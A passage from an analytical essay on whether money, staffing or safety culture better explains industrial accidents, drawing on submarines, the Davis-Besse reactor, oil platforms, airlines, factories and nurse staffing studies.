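The submarine force had advantages unrelated to SUBSAFE. Its crews are volunteers who pass a demanding selection process. The hazard is also easier to control with documents, because an inspector can test a weld and file the result, whereas a bridge team's skill fades and depends on who is on watch. It is less clear whether submarines had more money. In the late 1990s they made up nearly 30 per cent of the Navy's combat ships and used about 12 per cent of its budget, but they have small crews, so these figures do not show how well the Navy funded their maintenance.

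Submariners share some of the surface fleet's habits. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2018), a submarine officer wrote that his force had a "can-do culture" too, and that seamanship often got less attention when crews had too much to do. Task & Purpose quotes a sailor who said that a submarine may borrow 10 to 12 people from other crews before it deploys, much as the *McCain* had done.

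Navigation accidents provide a fairer comparison, because SUBSAFE does not cover navigation. In 2001 USS *Greeneville* surfaced underneath a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people. In 2005 USS *San Francisco* ran into an underwater mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the hull held and the crew got the submarine back to port. So even with selected crews and annual training on the loss of the *Thresher*, the submarine force had fatal navigation accidents like those of the *Fitzgerald* and the *McCain*. Its exceptional record is limited to the hazard that SUBSAFE controls.

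This is evidence against attributing that record to a generally better culture or a larger budget, since either should have improved navigation as well. The programme's rules are a more likely explanation, especially the power to withhold certification from a submarine whose records are incomplete. The surface fleet also had training standards and certificates, but its commanders could send a ship to sea after its certificates had expired. With more money, the Navy could have bought more training for those crews, but commanders would still have had to keep the ships in port long enough to complete it.

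## Nuclear plants and oil platforms: whether culture surveys predict safety

A survey that staff answer before anything goes wrong avoids the hindsight that affects accident inquiries. The best data of this kind come from the American nuclear industry, where one survey covered almost every plant. Regulators there took more interest in measuring safety culture after 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, in Ohio.

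### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

The water that cools a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Control rods enter the reactor through nozzles in its steel lid. If a nozzle cracks, water escapes and turns to steam, leaving acid on the lid. In March 2002 contractors were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped over, because the steel that should have held it was gone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, appointed a task force to find out why nobody had prevented this. The *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to bear the pressure, still held back the coolant.

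The NRC had asked vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks. Davis-Besse's owner, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), wanted to wait until the reactor shut down for refuelling in the spring. The NRC began preparing an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) reports that in 2006 FENOC admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements while seeking the delay, and agreed to pay $28 million. A jury later convicted two people of concealing facts and making false statements.

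The acid had been building up for years before the delay, which lasted less than seven weeks. During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, staff filmed what they called "mountains" of it on the lid. Workers took the cleaning equipment away after one day without consulting the engineer in charge, and put the lid back on schedule with acid still on it. A manager told the task force that the schedule had influenced this decision. The plant's quality auditors then praised the "aggressive cleaning", although they had checked only the paperwork, not the lid or the film.

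Davis-Besse had also cut its engineering budget by almost 60 per cent after inflation between 1991 and 2001, and the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123. By then, 11 of the 21 engineers responsible for particular systems had less than three years' experience in the role. The engineer who coordinated the work on acid corrosion also looked after several other systems. In 1990 staff proposed cutting larger openings in the structure above the lid to make inspection and cleaning easier. Managers cancelled the plan, revived it in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost.

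Lack of resources is therefore a better explanation here than at Boeing, though the task force did not study the effects of the cuts in detail. But many engineers and managers also believed that dry acid on a hot lid would do little damage, even after acid leaking from a valve at the same plant completely dissolved one of the valve's steel nuts in 1998. They also had plenty of signs of a leak. Filters that staff normally changed monthly eventually clogged in a day or two, and staff kept changing them without finding the source.

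*Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), a report by the plant's owner, FENOC, concluded from more than 120 interviews that its own managers had focused on production since the mid-1990s and done the minimum that regulations required. It also found that senior managers' pay rewarded production more than safety, and that staff assumed a problem was not serious unless someone proved that it was. FENOC needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, which gave it a reason to accept criticism, but it still stood by these findings years later during an insurance claim. The NRC was harsher and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, accused the company of "complete denial", meaning a belief that such cracking could not happen at Davis-Besse.

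The NRC's task force also criticised the agency itself. An NRC inspector knew about the acid on the lid in 2000 but did not tell his supervisor. The regional office considered Davis-Besse a good performer and was busy with plants that had worse records. In its 2014 digest, the NRC lists weaknesses in safety culture among the root causes. It made this judgement after the event, but much of the evidence, such as the film of the lid and the repeated deferrals, dates from before.

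New money and managers did not change the plant's culture quickly. A year after the discovery, consultants from Performance, Safety, and Health Associates interviewed 88 people, surveyed the staff and watched them work. Their *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) reported that the owner had provided the money needed for the restart, but that employees still disagreed about what putting safety first required of them and some were reluctant to take responsibility for problems. The NRC did not allow the plant to restart until 2004.

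### A survey of 63 nuclear sites

Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported on a leaked document in which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, warned that plants other than Davis-Besse might also be putting production ahead of safety. In 2010 INPO surveyed staff at 63 sites, 97 per cent of those operating in the United States. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, compared the answers with each site's safety record in the same year and the next.

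INPO invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, and 48 per cent of them responded. Morrow and colleagues used 2,876 sets of answers, an average of 46 per site. Respondents rated statements from 1 to 7. The final version of the survey had 60 statements, grouped under nine headings such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and quality of training. The researchers averaged the answers for each site and calculated how strongly the averages correlated with 11 measures of performance.

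The table gives these correlations for the overall score and eight of the measures. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means a perfect one in which higher scores go with fewer problems. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints made to the NRC by site staff | −0.21 | −0.36* |
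| Inspection findings that the NRC linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Sites with better scores generally had fewer problems, but the relationship was modest. If both scores and performance follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.3 means that a site in the lower half of the survey has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the worse half for performance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The survey could help a regulator choose which plants to visit first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to close one.

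Morrow and colleagues conclude that the scores matched current performance more consistently than later performance. The clearest evidence is that all nine headings together significantly predicted five of the 11 measures in 2010 but only two in 2011. However, the overall score's average correlation barely changed, from −0.26 in 2010 to −0.27 in 2011. Individual results were less stable. The correlation between training scores and the number of emergency shutdowns was −0.46 in 2010, the strongest for any heading and shutdowns that year, but only −0.09 in 2011. With only 63 sites, one year's strongest result may be largely luck.

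Some of the measures also depend on people's opinions. The employees who complain to the NRC come from the same workforce that answers the survey, so a discontented site could score badly on both for reasons unrelated to the reactor. Inspectors decide which findings point to wider weaknesses, and a site's reputation may influence them. Emergency shutdowns and chemical impurities are better evidence because opinion affects them much less. Both correlated significantly with the overall score in both years.

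The study did not measure plants' funding. A well-funded plant can afford good training and sound equipment, which would both improve its survey scores and reduce its shutdowns. Studies of plant ownership and profit consider finances but do not measure culture. Morrow and colleagues say that one survey cannot establish cause. Two of the three worked for the NRC and the third for INPO, so their employers had an interest in culture being worth measuring, though the researchers' decision to publish mixed results makes them more credible.

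### Whether injuries change the answers

Many more studies compare safety climate with everyday injuries, and meta-analyses combine their results to estimate an average effect. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found an average correlation of −0.39 between the climate of a group or organisation and its accidents and injuries, based on six studies. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found −0.24, based on 11. Both figures are corrected for imprecise questionnaires. They may differ partly because Beus and colleagues counted only injuries after the survey, whereas Christian and colleagues did not separate earlier injuries from later ones.

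The order of events matters because workers learn something about their employer from an injury. If a colleague loses a finger in a machine that managers had promised to repair, workers will probably rate management lower in the next survey. Many researchers had surveyed workers about safety climate, compared the answers with injuries from previous years, and treated the correlation as the effect of climate on injuries. Beus and colleagues argue that such studies measure the effect of injuries on climate.

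They found a correlation of −0.29 between earlier injuries and the climate of a group or organisation, slightly stronger than the −0.24 for later injuries. The samples were small and the margins of error overlap almost completely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke (2006) found a stronger correlation for later injuries (−0.33) than for earlier ones (−0.22), but it mixed individuals' opinions with group averages. Climate and injuries may well affect each other, but hazardous work or neglected equipment could also produce the correlation by worsening both.

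These findings weaken the evidence from any survey conducted after an accident, such as the Baker Panel's at Texas City. The 2010 nuclear survey has a milder version of this problem because it ran from June to August, after some of that year's shutdowns, which could have affected the answers. The 2011 results avoid this, although a plant's existing problems may have continued into that year.

Beus and colleagues also found that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Managers leave, equipment changes, and the survey goes out of date. This seriously limits its use for predicting disasters, because a plant may run for decades without one. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites several meta-analyses in calling safety climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes". That is fair for everyday injuries, but injury rates are a poor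 guide to process safety, as BP discovered. Of the 11 measures at the nuclear sites, only the staff accident rate had no significant correlation with the overall survey score in either year, although two of the survey's nine headings did correlate with the accident rate in 2011.

### The Snorre A platform

On 28 November 2004 gas escaped from a well beneath Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform in the North Sea, and rose through the water around it. Most of the people on board left by helicopter while a small crew stayed to pump heavy mud into the well. They stopped the leak and nobody was hurt, but a spark could have destroyed the platform. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority considered it one of the most serious incidents in the history of the country's oil industry.

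Workers on Snorre A had completed a safety culture survey in 2003. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares their answers with two investigations of the blowout. The survey results were favourable, but the investigators described an organisation in which people departed from procedures, assessed risks poorly and got too little attention from managers when planning work on the well.

A single platform is not enough evidence that surveys are useless. With correlations as weak as those at the nuclear sites, some well-rated organisations will have serious accidents. The investigators also knew about the blowout when they judged the culture, so they may have made it look worse than it was. But anyone using the survey to decide whether Snorre A needed a closer look would probably have concluded that it did not.

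### What a questionnaire misses

Vaughan doubts that surveys can measure safety culture, because people cannot report a danger they do not recognise. The nuclear survey included the statement that safety takes priority over production. Many of Davis-Besse's staff could honestly have agreed with it in 2000, because they did not think the acid on the lid was a safety problem.

Respondents also tend to rate themselves generously. In the nuclear survey, statements about personal responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection with how the sites performed. Questions about management were more useful, and Beus and colleagues likewise found perceived management commitment to be the most reliable predictor of injuries.

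Other researchers have had trouble with questionnaires. In *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, Brookhaven National Laboratory reported that a scale meant to measure safety culture did not distinguish between groups within a plant that should have differed. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, found that interviews at Norway's rail administration gave different results from the questionnaire, and concluded that a questionnaire alone was not enough. The consultants at Davis-Besse used interviews and observation for the same reason, but this took four people about two weeks at one plant.

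### Whether "culture" is the right explanation

Some sociologists object to the concept of safety culture as well as the questionnaires. Susan Silbey argued in a 2009 review, *Taming Prometheus*, that talk of safety culture usually reduces it to attitudes that managers can instil in workers, which draws attention away from who has power and whose interests conflict. Her criticism fits the cleaning at Davis-Besse in 2000, where the engineer in charge may have had an excellent attitude to safety but other people could take the equipment away without asking.

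Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written about both BP disasters, accepts that culture matters but thinks it comes from an organisation's structure, including who reports to whom and what earns a bonus. A company that wants people to take hazards seriously should therefore give its safety specialists authority and change what it pays managers for, instead of running a campaign about values. The Navy's submarine programme works in much this way, and FENOC's finding about senior managers' pay also supports his view.

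The survey evidence does not show whether Hopkins is right, because the questionnaires mix culture with structure. A third of the statements in the nuclear survey concerned management commitment, and one of these was that the plant routinely rewards people for reporting safety issues. If sites where respondents agreed with it had fewer shutdowns, the rewards themselves might be the reason.

The best reply to Hopkins is that good structures do not work if people ignore them. FENOC concluded that its corrosion and inspection programmes would have prevented the serious damage if staff had followed them. Hopkins could answer that the production bonuses and overworked engineers were also part of the structure. But neither the bonuses nor the overwork explains why so many people still believed the acid was harmless after it had dissolved part of a valve, a shared assumption that can reasonably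 be called culture.

Safety culture may also be a useful concept even if nobody can measure it well. Norwegian regulations require oil companies to have a sound health, safety and environment culture. *Regulating the Intangible* concludes that this requirement is unsuitable for issuing orders and checking compliance, but has helped the regulator and the industry deal with informal aspects of safety that they might otherwise have overlooked.

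For a known hazard, a specific rule can be more dependable. In 2010 staff at Davis-Besse again found cracked nozzles, this time in the replacement lid, during an inspection that the NRC began requiring after the 2002 incident. According to the NRC's digest, the cracks could have led to a similar situation without that inspection.

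## Airlines, factories and hospitals: statistics on money, staffing and harm

Economists have compared the finances of many firms with their accidents and injuries, and health researchers have compared nurses' workloads with patients' deaths. This research helps to show whether people come to more harm when money or staff run short. Unlike the nuclear survey, most of it leaves out safety culture, so it cannot show whether culture matters more than money or staffing.

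Simple comparisons of firms' finances and accident rates can mislead. Accidents are expensive, so a firm may be poor because it has had them. Bad managers may also lose money and neglect safety. Researchers therefore need to rule out both explanations.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She measured their financial health by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. She counted accidents that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. The average airline had 1.3 such accidents a year. She used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events. In this model, an airline's expected number of accidents is its number of flights multiplied by an accident rate that depends on its margin and on conditions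 such as average flight length.

Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, so that the cost of an accident could not affect the profits she was using to explain it. An increase of 7.6 percentage points in the margin, a typical difference in her data, was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42, or one fewer in every four million flights. The estimate narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

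The link between profits and safety became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. This counts against the explanation that some airlines simply have better managers, because a permanently well-run airline would be well run in both good and bad years. New managers could still have improved profits and safety together.

The effect appeared mainly in smaller airlines. The table shows the change associated with a one-percentage-point increase in margin. The ranges cover different versions of Rose's model.

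| Airline's average flights per year | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 2.0 to 2.8% fewer | 4 to 8% fewer |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 0.4 to 1.8% fewer | 1.9 to 2.7% fewer |
| Over 225,000 | Between 0.7% fewer and 0.2% more | 0.7 to 1.4% more |

Incidents are hazardous events that end without serious harm. They are far more common than accidents, and only the incident data were strong enough to show that airline size made a difference. But airlines report many incidents themselves, and a careful airline may report more of them. Rose argued that struggling airlines would probably report fewer, which would hide the link between financial trouble and incidents at small and medium airlines rather than create it.

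Her explanation for the difference is that the FAA may watch the largest airlines more closely, which leaves them less freedom to cut safety work, and that these airlines can borrow more easily when profits fall. She had no figures on safety spending to test this. If she is right about the FAA, a regulator can partly protect passengers from an airline's financial troubles.

Later research on airlines has produced mixed results. *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) lists 11 earlier studies. Six found a link between safety and profitability, four did not, and one examined how crashes affect aircraft manufacturers' shares. In the paper's own analysis of US airlines from 1991 to 2018, more profitable airlines were less likely to have an accident, and their accidents were less severe. But among airlines that had accidents,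 the more profitable ones had more of them.

Profit is also an imperfect measure of what an airline can afford, because spending less on maintenance raises profit, at least for a while.

### Sudden gains and losses of cash

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied injuries at 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. They compared each workplace with itself in other years. When a company's debt rose by about 22 per cent of its assets, a typical difference in the sample, the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6 per cent higher the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5 per cent. Injury rates were unrelated to a company's later debt, which suggests that injuries were not causing the borrowing.

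Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Lasting differences between companies may therefore explain the link.

Some of the reasons companies borrow could also affect safety directly. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events unrelated to safety that changed how much cash some companies had. In 2004 Congress temporarily let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent. In 2007 and 2008 the credit markets froze, and companies whose debts were falling due struggled to refinance them. Oil prices also rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, which gave oil companies more money to spend on their other businesses.

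For each event, they compared the change in injuries at affected workplaces with the change at similar unaffected ones, a method called difference-in-differences. For the oil price, they looked only at workplaces that did not produce oil. Injury rates fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. A gain or loss of 14.6 per cent of a company's assets would change its injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent. The actual gains and losses were much smaller, and they estimated that the tax holiday reduced injuries by only about 2.4 per cent.

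Each test has weaknesses. Injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the credit crisis. The oil test involved only 19 companies. The tax holiday provides the best comparison, but one of its two estimates lost statistical significance when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within industries. The three results are more convincing together, because the events affected different companies and a single hidden cause could not easily explain them all. But they concern everyday injuries, so they are weak evidence about process safety.

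Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that safety is especially vulnerable when money runs short, because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. In support of this view, *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety suffered after companies broke the terms of their loans, which gave lenders the power to press for cost cuts.

Cohn and Wardlaw cite contrary evidence from a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, in which companies with more debt had fewer violations of safety rules. They respond that the study's sample was small, and that a company can save money in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule.

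Mining is a better counterexample. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and safety violations at US metal mines rose substantially when metal prices did, although the mines were earning more. A higher price makes each lost hour of production more costly, so managers have more reason to keep the mine running. Injuries fell when a price change increased only a mine's cash flow, but the stronger incentive to produce usually outweighed this effect.

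### Firms close to a target

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University looked at how close airlines were to their profit goals, rather than how profitable they were. His 2013 study covered 133 US airlines and 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, the risk was highest when an airline was close to its goal. For every 10 per cent an airline moved above or below its goal, an accident became 7 per cent less likely. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents. He did not think managers consciously cut safety to reach a goal, but noted that people take risks to achieve goals without realising it.

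If Madsen is right, an airline in deep financial trouble may be safer than one slightly short of its goal, and lack of money alone can't easily explain that. Pérez-Granja and colleagues, however, describe his paper as finding more accidents below the goal and fewer above it. Madsen's own account deserves more weight, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on this study alone.

An unprofitable airline might become more careful after an accident. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, among airlines with above-average safety records, the less profitable increased their aircraft sales by 55 per cent after an accident that destroyed an aircraft, and the more profitable by 29 per cent. The researchers think struggling airlines acted because another accident could have put them out of business. But selling a suspect model is a visible decision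 made by senior managers, and the same airline may still be saving money on routine maintenance.

The evidence on targets is stronger for companies that financial analysts follow. Analysts forecast each company's quarterly earnings, and investors react badly to even small misses. eBay's share price once fell 22 per cent after the company missed a forecast by one cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used injury data that US workplaces sent to OSHA between 2002 and 2011. They compared companies that met the forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, with companies that missed it or beat it by more.

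Companies that met or just beat the earnings forecast had injury rates about 12 per cent higher, according to the pair's summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Their median was 4.24 injuries a year per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 in the other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Among those that met or just beat the forecast, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more.

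Neither shortage nor high demand explains this pattern well. Shortage should have produced the most injuries at companies that missed their forecasts, and high demand at those that beat them comfortably. The link was also weaker where unions were strong or injuries cost the company more, such as in states with expensive workers' compensation and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

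However, companies do not land just above a forecast by chance. Some may have managers who always care more about short-term results than about safety, which would be closer to a cultural explanation. Caskey and Ozel also had to use discretionary spending as a substitute for safety spending, because companies do not report safety spending separately.

Other research described in UCLA Anderson Review supports the idea that targets matter. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that sites within easy reach of head office normally had fewer workplace violations, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet forecasts. Other research from 2020 found that injuries fell in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies. Cohn and Wardlaw's results would predict more injuries, because such buyouts usually add debt. But buyouts also free managers from quarterly forecasts,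 and the new owners want a clean safety record when they sell.

### Reactors sold to profit-seeking owners

When US states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity. In her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

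Her explanation is that owners selling power in a competitive market had a financial reason to prevent the kinds of safety incidents that stop a reactor. An independent company earns nothing from a reactor that is shut down, whereas a regulated utility can often recover its costs from customers.

Financial incentives may not encourage owners to look for a hidden problem when doing so means shutting down, as when Davis-Besse's owner asked to postpone an inspection. Hausman's comparison also cannot rule out that buyers chose reactors they expected to improve. But her results are good evidence against assuming that a cost-conscious owner is always more dangerous than one with a protected income.

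### Nurses' workloads and deaths

Staffing is easier to study in hospitals, because deaths are common enough to count and researchers can measure how many patients each nurse has. Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2014) used records of 422,730 surgical patients aged 50 or over in 300 hospitals for *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries*, part of the European project RN4CAST. They calculated workloads from a survey of 26,516 nurses.

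Each additional patient per nurse raised a patient's odds of dying in hospital within 30 days by 7 per cent. With an overall death rate of 1.3 per cent, that is about nine more deaths per 10,000 patients. The odds of death were also 7 per cent lower in hospitals where the share of nurses with a degree was ten percentage points higher.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals. Nurses in Spain averaged 12.7 patients each and nurses in Norway 5.2, yet the death rate among surgical patients was 1.3 per cent in Spain and 1.5 per cent in Norway. When Aiken and colleagues compared hospitals within each country, they still found no link between workload and deaths. They found one only after they also adjusted for how ill the patients were, what surgery they had, and hospital features such as size and technology.

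Such adjustments are reasonable, because hospitals with sicker patients probably employ more nurses, which would hide the benefit of the extra nurses. But if the records missed some differences between patients, the estimate could be too high or too low.

Most research on nurse staffing has similar limits. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, an overview of the field, describes a 2014 review of 35 studies that found strong evidence of more deaths and falls where fewer nurses were on duty. Almost all of those studies compared hospitals at a single point in time, so they could not show what happened when a hospital hired more nurses.

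From July 2016, the Australian state of Queensland required 27 public hospitals to average no more than four patients per nurse on general adult wards during the day and seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients, before the law took effect and two years afterwards.

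| | 27 hospitals under the law | 28 comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, 2016 | 142,986 | 88,916 |
| Patients, 2018 | 160,167 | 97,086 |
| Change in odds of death within 30 days | −11% | +7% (not statistically significant) |
| Change in odds of readmission within 7 days | No change | +6% |

McHugh and colleagues also estimated that one fewer patient per nurse reduced the odds of death by 7 per cent, almost the same as the European figure. At that rate, staffing could account for the whole 11 per cent fall only if hospitals under the law had cut the average workload by about 1.6 patients per nurse. Some of the fall may therefore have had other causes, although the estimate is imprecise. The researchers calculated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

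The state had not chosen the hospitals at random. Only 36 of the 55 had enough survey responses to measure staffing reliably, because about 30 per cent of nurses responded. Queensland's health department, which introduced the ratios, also helped fund the research. Even so, following the same hospitals before and after the law provides better evidence of causation than comparing well-staffed hospitals with poorly staffed ones.

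More recent research has not improved on this design. *Relationship Between the Nurse–Patient Ratio and Adverse Events in Conventional Hospitalization Units*, published in November 2025, reports a strong correlation (0.53) between poor staffing and deaths, but it covers only one Spanish hospital, where each nurse had between 8 and 13 patients, depending on the shift.

### Staffing and safety climate in the same hospitals

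The Queensland researchers also asked nurses to rate safety, so their study comes close to measuring staffing and safety climate together. Their presentation, *RN4CAST Australia* (2021), reports that before the law, each additional patient per nurse was associated with 32 per cent higher odds that a nurse would rate patient safety as less than excellent. After the law, a reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 35 per cent lower odds that a nurse would give the hospital a failing grade for safety.

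These ratings may partly reflect workload, since the same nurses reported both. A nurse with too many patients has good reason to think the ward is unsafe, whatever the managers' attitude. Safety ratings therefore should not count as evidence of a separate, cultural cause unless the analysis accounts for staffing.

The European study addressed the opposite problem by adjusting for nurses' views of their working environment. Workload still predicted deaths, so low staffing was probably not just a sign of a badly run hospital. The adjustment may have understated the effect of staffing. If a shortage of nurses damages the working environment, and a poor environment leads to deaths, adjusting for the environment removes from the estimate part of the harm the shortage caused.

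### Telling a shortage from a target

A shortage of money and a demanding earnings target can both lead managers to cut training or rush work. A shortage does the most harm in firms that cannot raise more money, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's results. A target does the most harm in firms that can only just reach it, including profitable ones, which fits Caskey and Ozel's results. A company may face both pressures in different years.

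Extra money should help an organisation that is short of it, but it will help less if the shortage comes from a financial target and executives respond by promising investors still higher profits. BP's Texas City refinery, for example, was short of money because of cost targets that BP had set for itself.

A firm's total wealth seems to matter less than a sudden loss of cash. Rose found no clear effect of profits on accidents at the largest airlines, and the safest reactors in Hausman's study did not necessarily have the most generous owners. Managers who lose cash unexpectedly have to save quickly, and they can postpone training or maintenance with no noticeable effect at first. But none of these researchers directly compared a sudden loss with a budget that had always been small, so this is an inference.

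The evidence is strongest for having enough staff where the danger arises. Before the Queensland law, nearly a third of nurses said they had too few colleagues to detect early signs that a patient was getting worse. A wealthy organisation can have the same problem, as BP did when it left one operator to run three refinery units during a start-up. Queensland's law set the number of nurses on each shift, so managers could not comply by spending more on something else.

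## How budgets and culture act on each other, and what accident reports can prove

Most of the statistical studies cover either money or culture, but in several of the accidents budgets and culture had changed each other. BP's analysts, for example, found that staff at Texas City had become used to budget cuts and no longer challenged them. Researchers have built three models of how this happens, which help explain why tight budgets and weak safety cultures so often appear together and why investigators struggle to separate their effects.

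### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes a workplace as a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, more work than people will accept, and unsafe work. Within them, people have some freedom in how they do their jobs and keep trying small variations. Managers encourage the variations that save money, and workers prefer the ones that save effort. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary, so an organisation can drift there without anyone deciding to take more risk.

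Backup protections make this drift hard to notice. If a plant has several defences against the same accident, someone can neglect one and nothing happens. The danger of skipping a check then depends on what people in other departments have skipped, which the person skipping it usually cannot see. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and the ship's design had each tried to save money or time in their own area, and together they had left the ferry close to disaster. He argues that if the crew had avoided the mistake that sank it, another would probably have sunk it later.

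In this model, safety culture is a pressure in the opposite direction, and it works only while someone keeps it up. NASA's experience after *Challenger* fits this well. Rasmussen also doubts that wider safety margins are a lasting remedy, because people under pressure gradually use them up. He would rather make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. The Navy's submarine programme does something similar, since everyone knows from a missing record that a submarine is not fit to dive.

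The model predicts the direction of drift but not its speed, so it does not predict how often accidents will happen, and neither does Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, which includes the condition of the machines and the skills of the staff. Capability declines unless people spend time maintaining it. The trap closes in four steps:

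1. Output falls below its target, and managers press for more work.
2. Staff give up breaks and work overtime. When that is not enough, they take time from maintenance and training.
3. Output rises at once, because machines that would have been idle for maintenance are running and have not yet deteriorated.
4. Breakdowns increase months later. Output falls again, managers press harder, and staff have even less time for maintenance.

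Escaping the trap means accepting lower output for a while, because staff have to shut down machines that still work in order to maintain them. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it was spending 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants were running 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. Earlier cuts had left its mechanics repairing breakdowns instead of preventing them. Du Pont then introduced a training game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw what happened when they postponed maintenance. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at plants that adopted the programme and rose by 7 per cent at 23 similar plants that did not.

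The trap also affects what managers believe about their staff. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more hours of work a week from each employee. Under pressure, employees find two hours by wasting less time and four by skipping maintenance and training. The manager sees only the extra output, concludes that the staff had been slacking for six hours a week, and so applies more pressure at the next shortfall. At one company, managers blamed a failed improvement programme on the engineers' "Wild West culture", while the engineers said they had never had time to learn the new methods. Companies also promote people who rescue late projects, and these people tend to promote others like themselves. A shortage of time can therefore create a culture that persists after the shortage ends.

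BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, shows how money and beliefs can both hold back improvements. It fell into the trap after cutting costs in the 1980s and adopted Du Pont's game in 1994. One team then spent $5,000 to stop a waste of butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years but had believed that they had no time or money for improvements. Under the wider programme, maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, which managers accepted because the game had led them to expect it. Pumps eventually ran for an average of 58 months between failures, up from 12, and safety incidents fell by three-quarters.

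These results are encouraging, but the Du Pont plants that adopted the programme may already have had better managers, and much of the evidence from Lima comes from conference papers about the refinery's own programme. The evidence is also more about breakdowns than disasters. A neglected pump fails within months or years, but a neglected safety valve may not matter for decades, so the trap is probably even harder to recognise in process safety. *The Capability Trap* also applies the model to American health care, child abuse and the fatal collapse of a bridge in Minneapolis. This range suggests that the pattern is common, but also that it is easy to find in almost any failure in hindsight.

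### Simulating NASA's safety organisation

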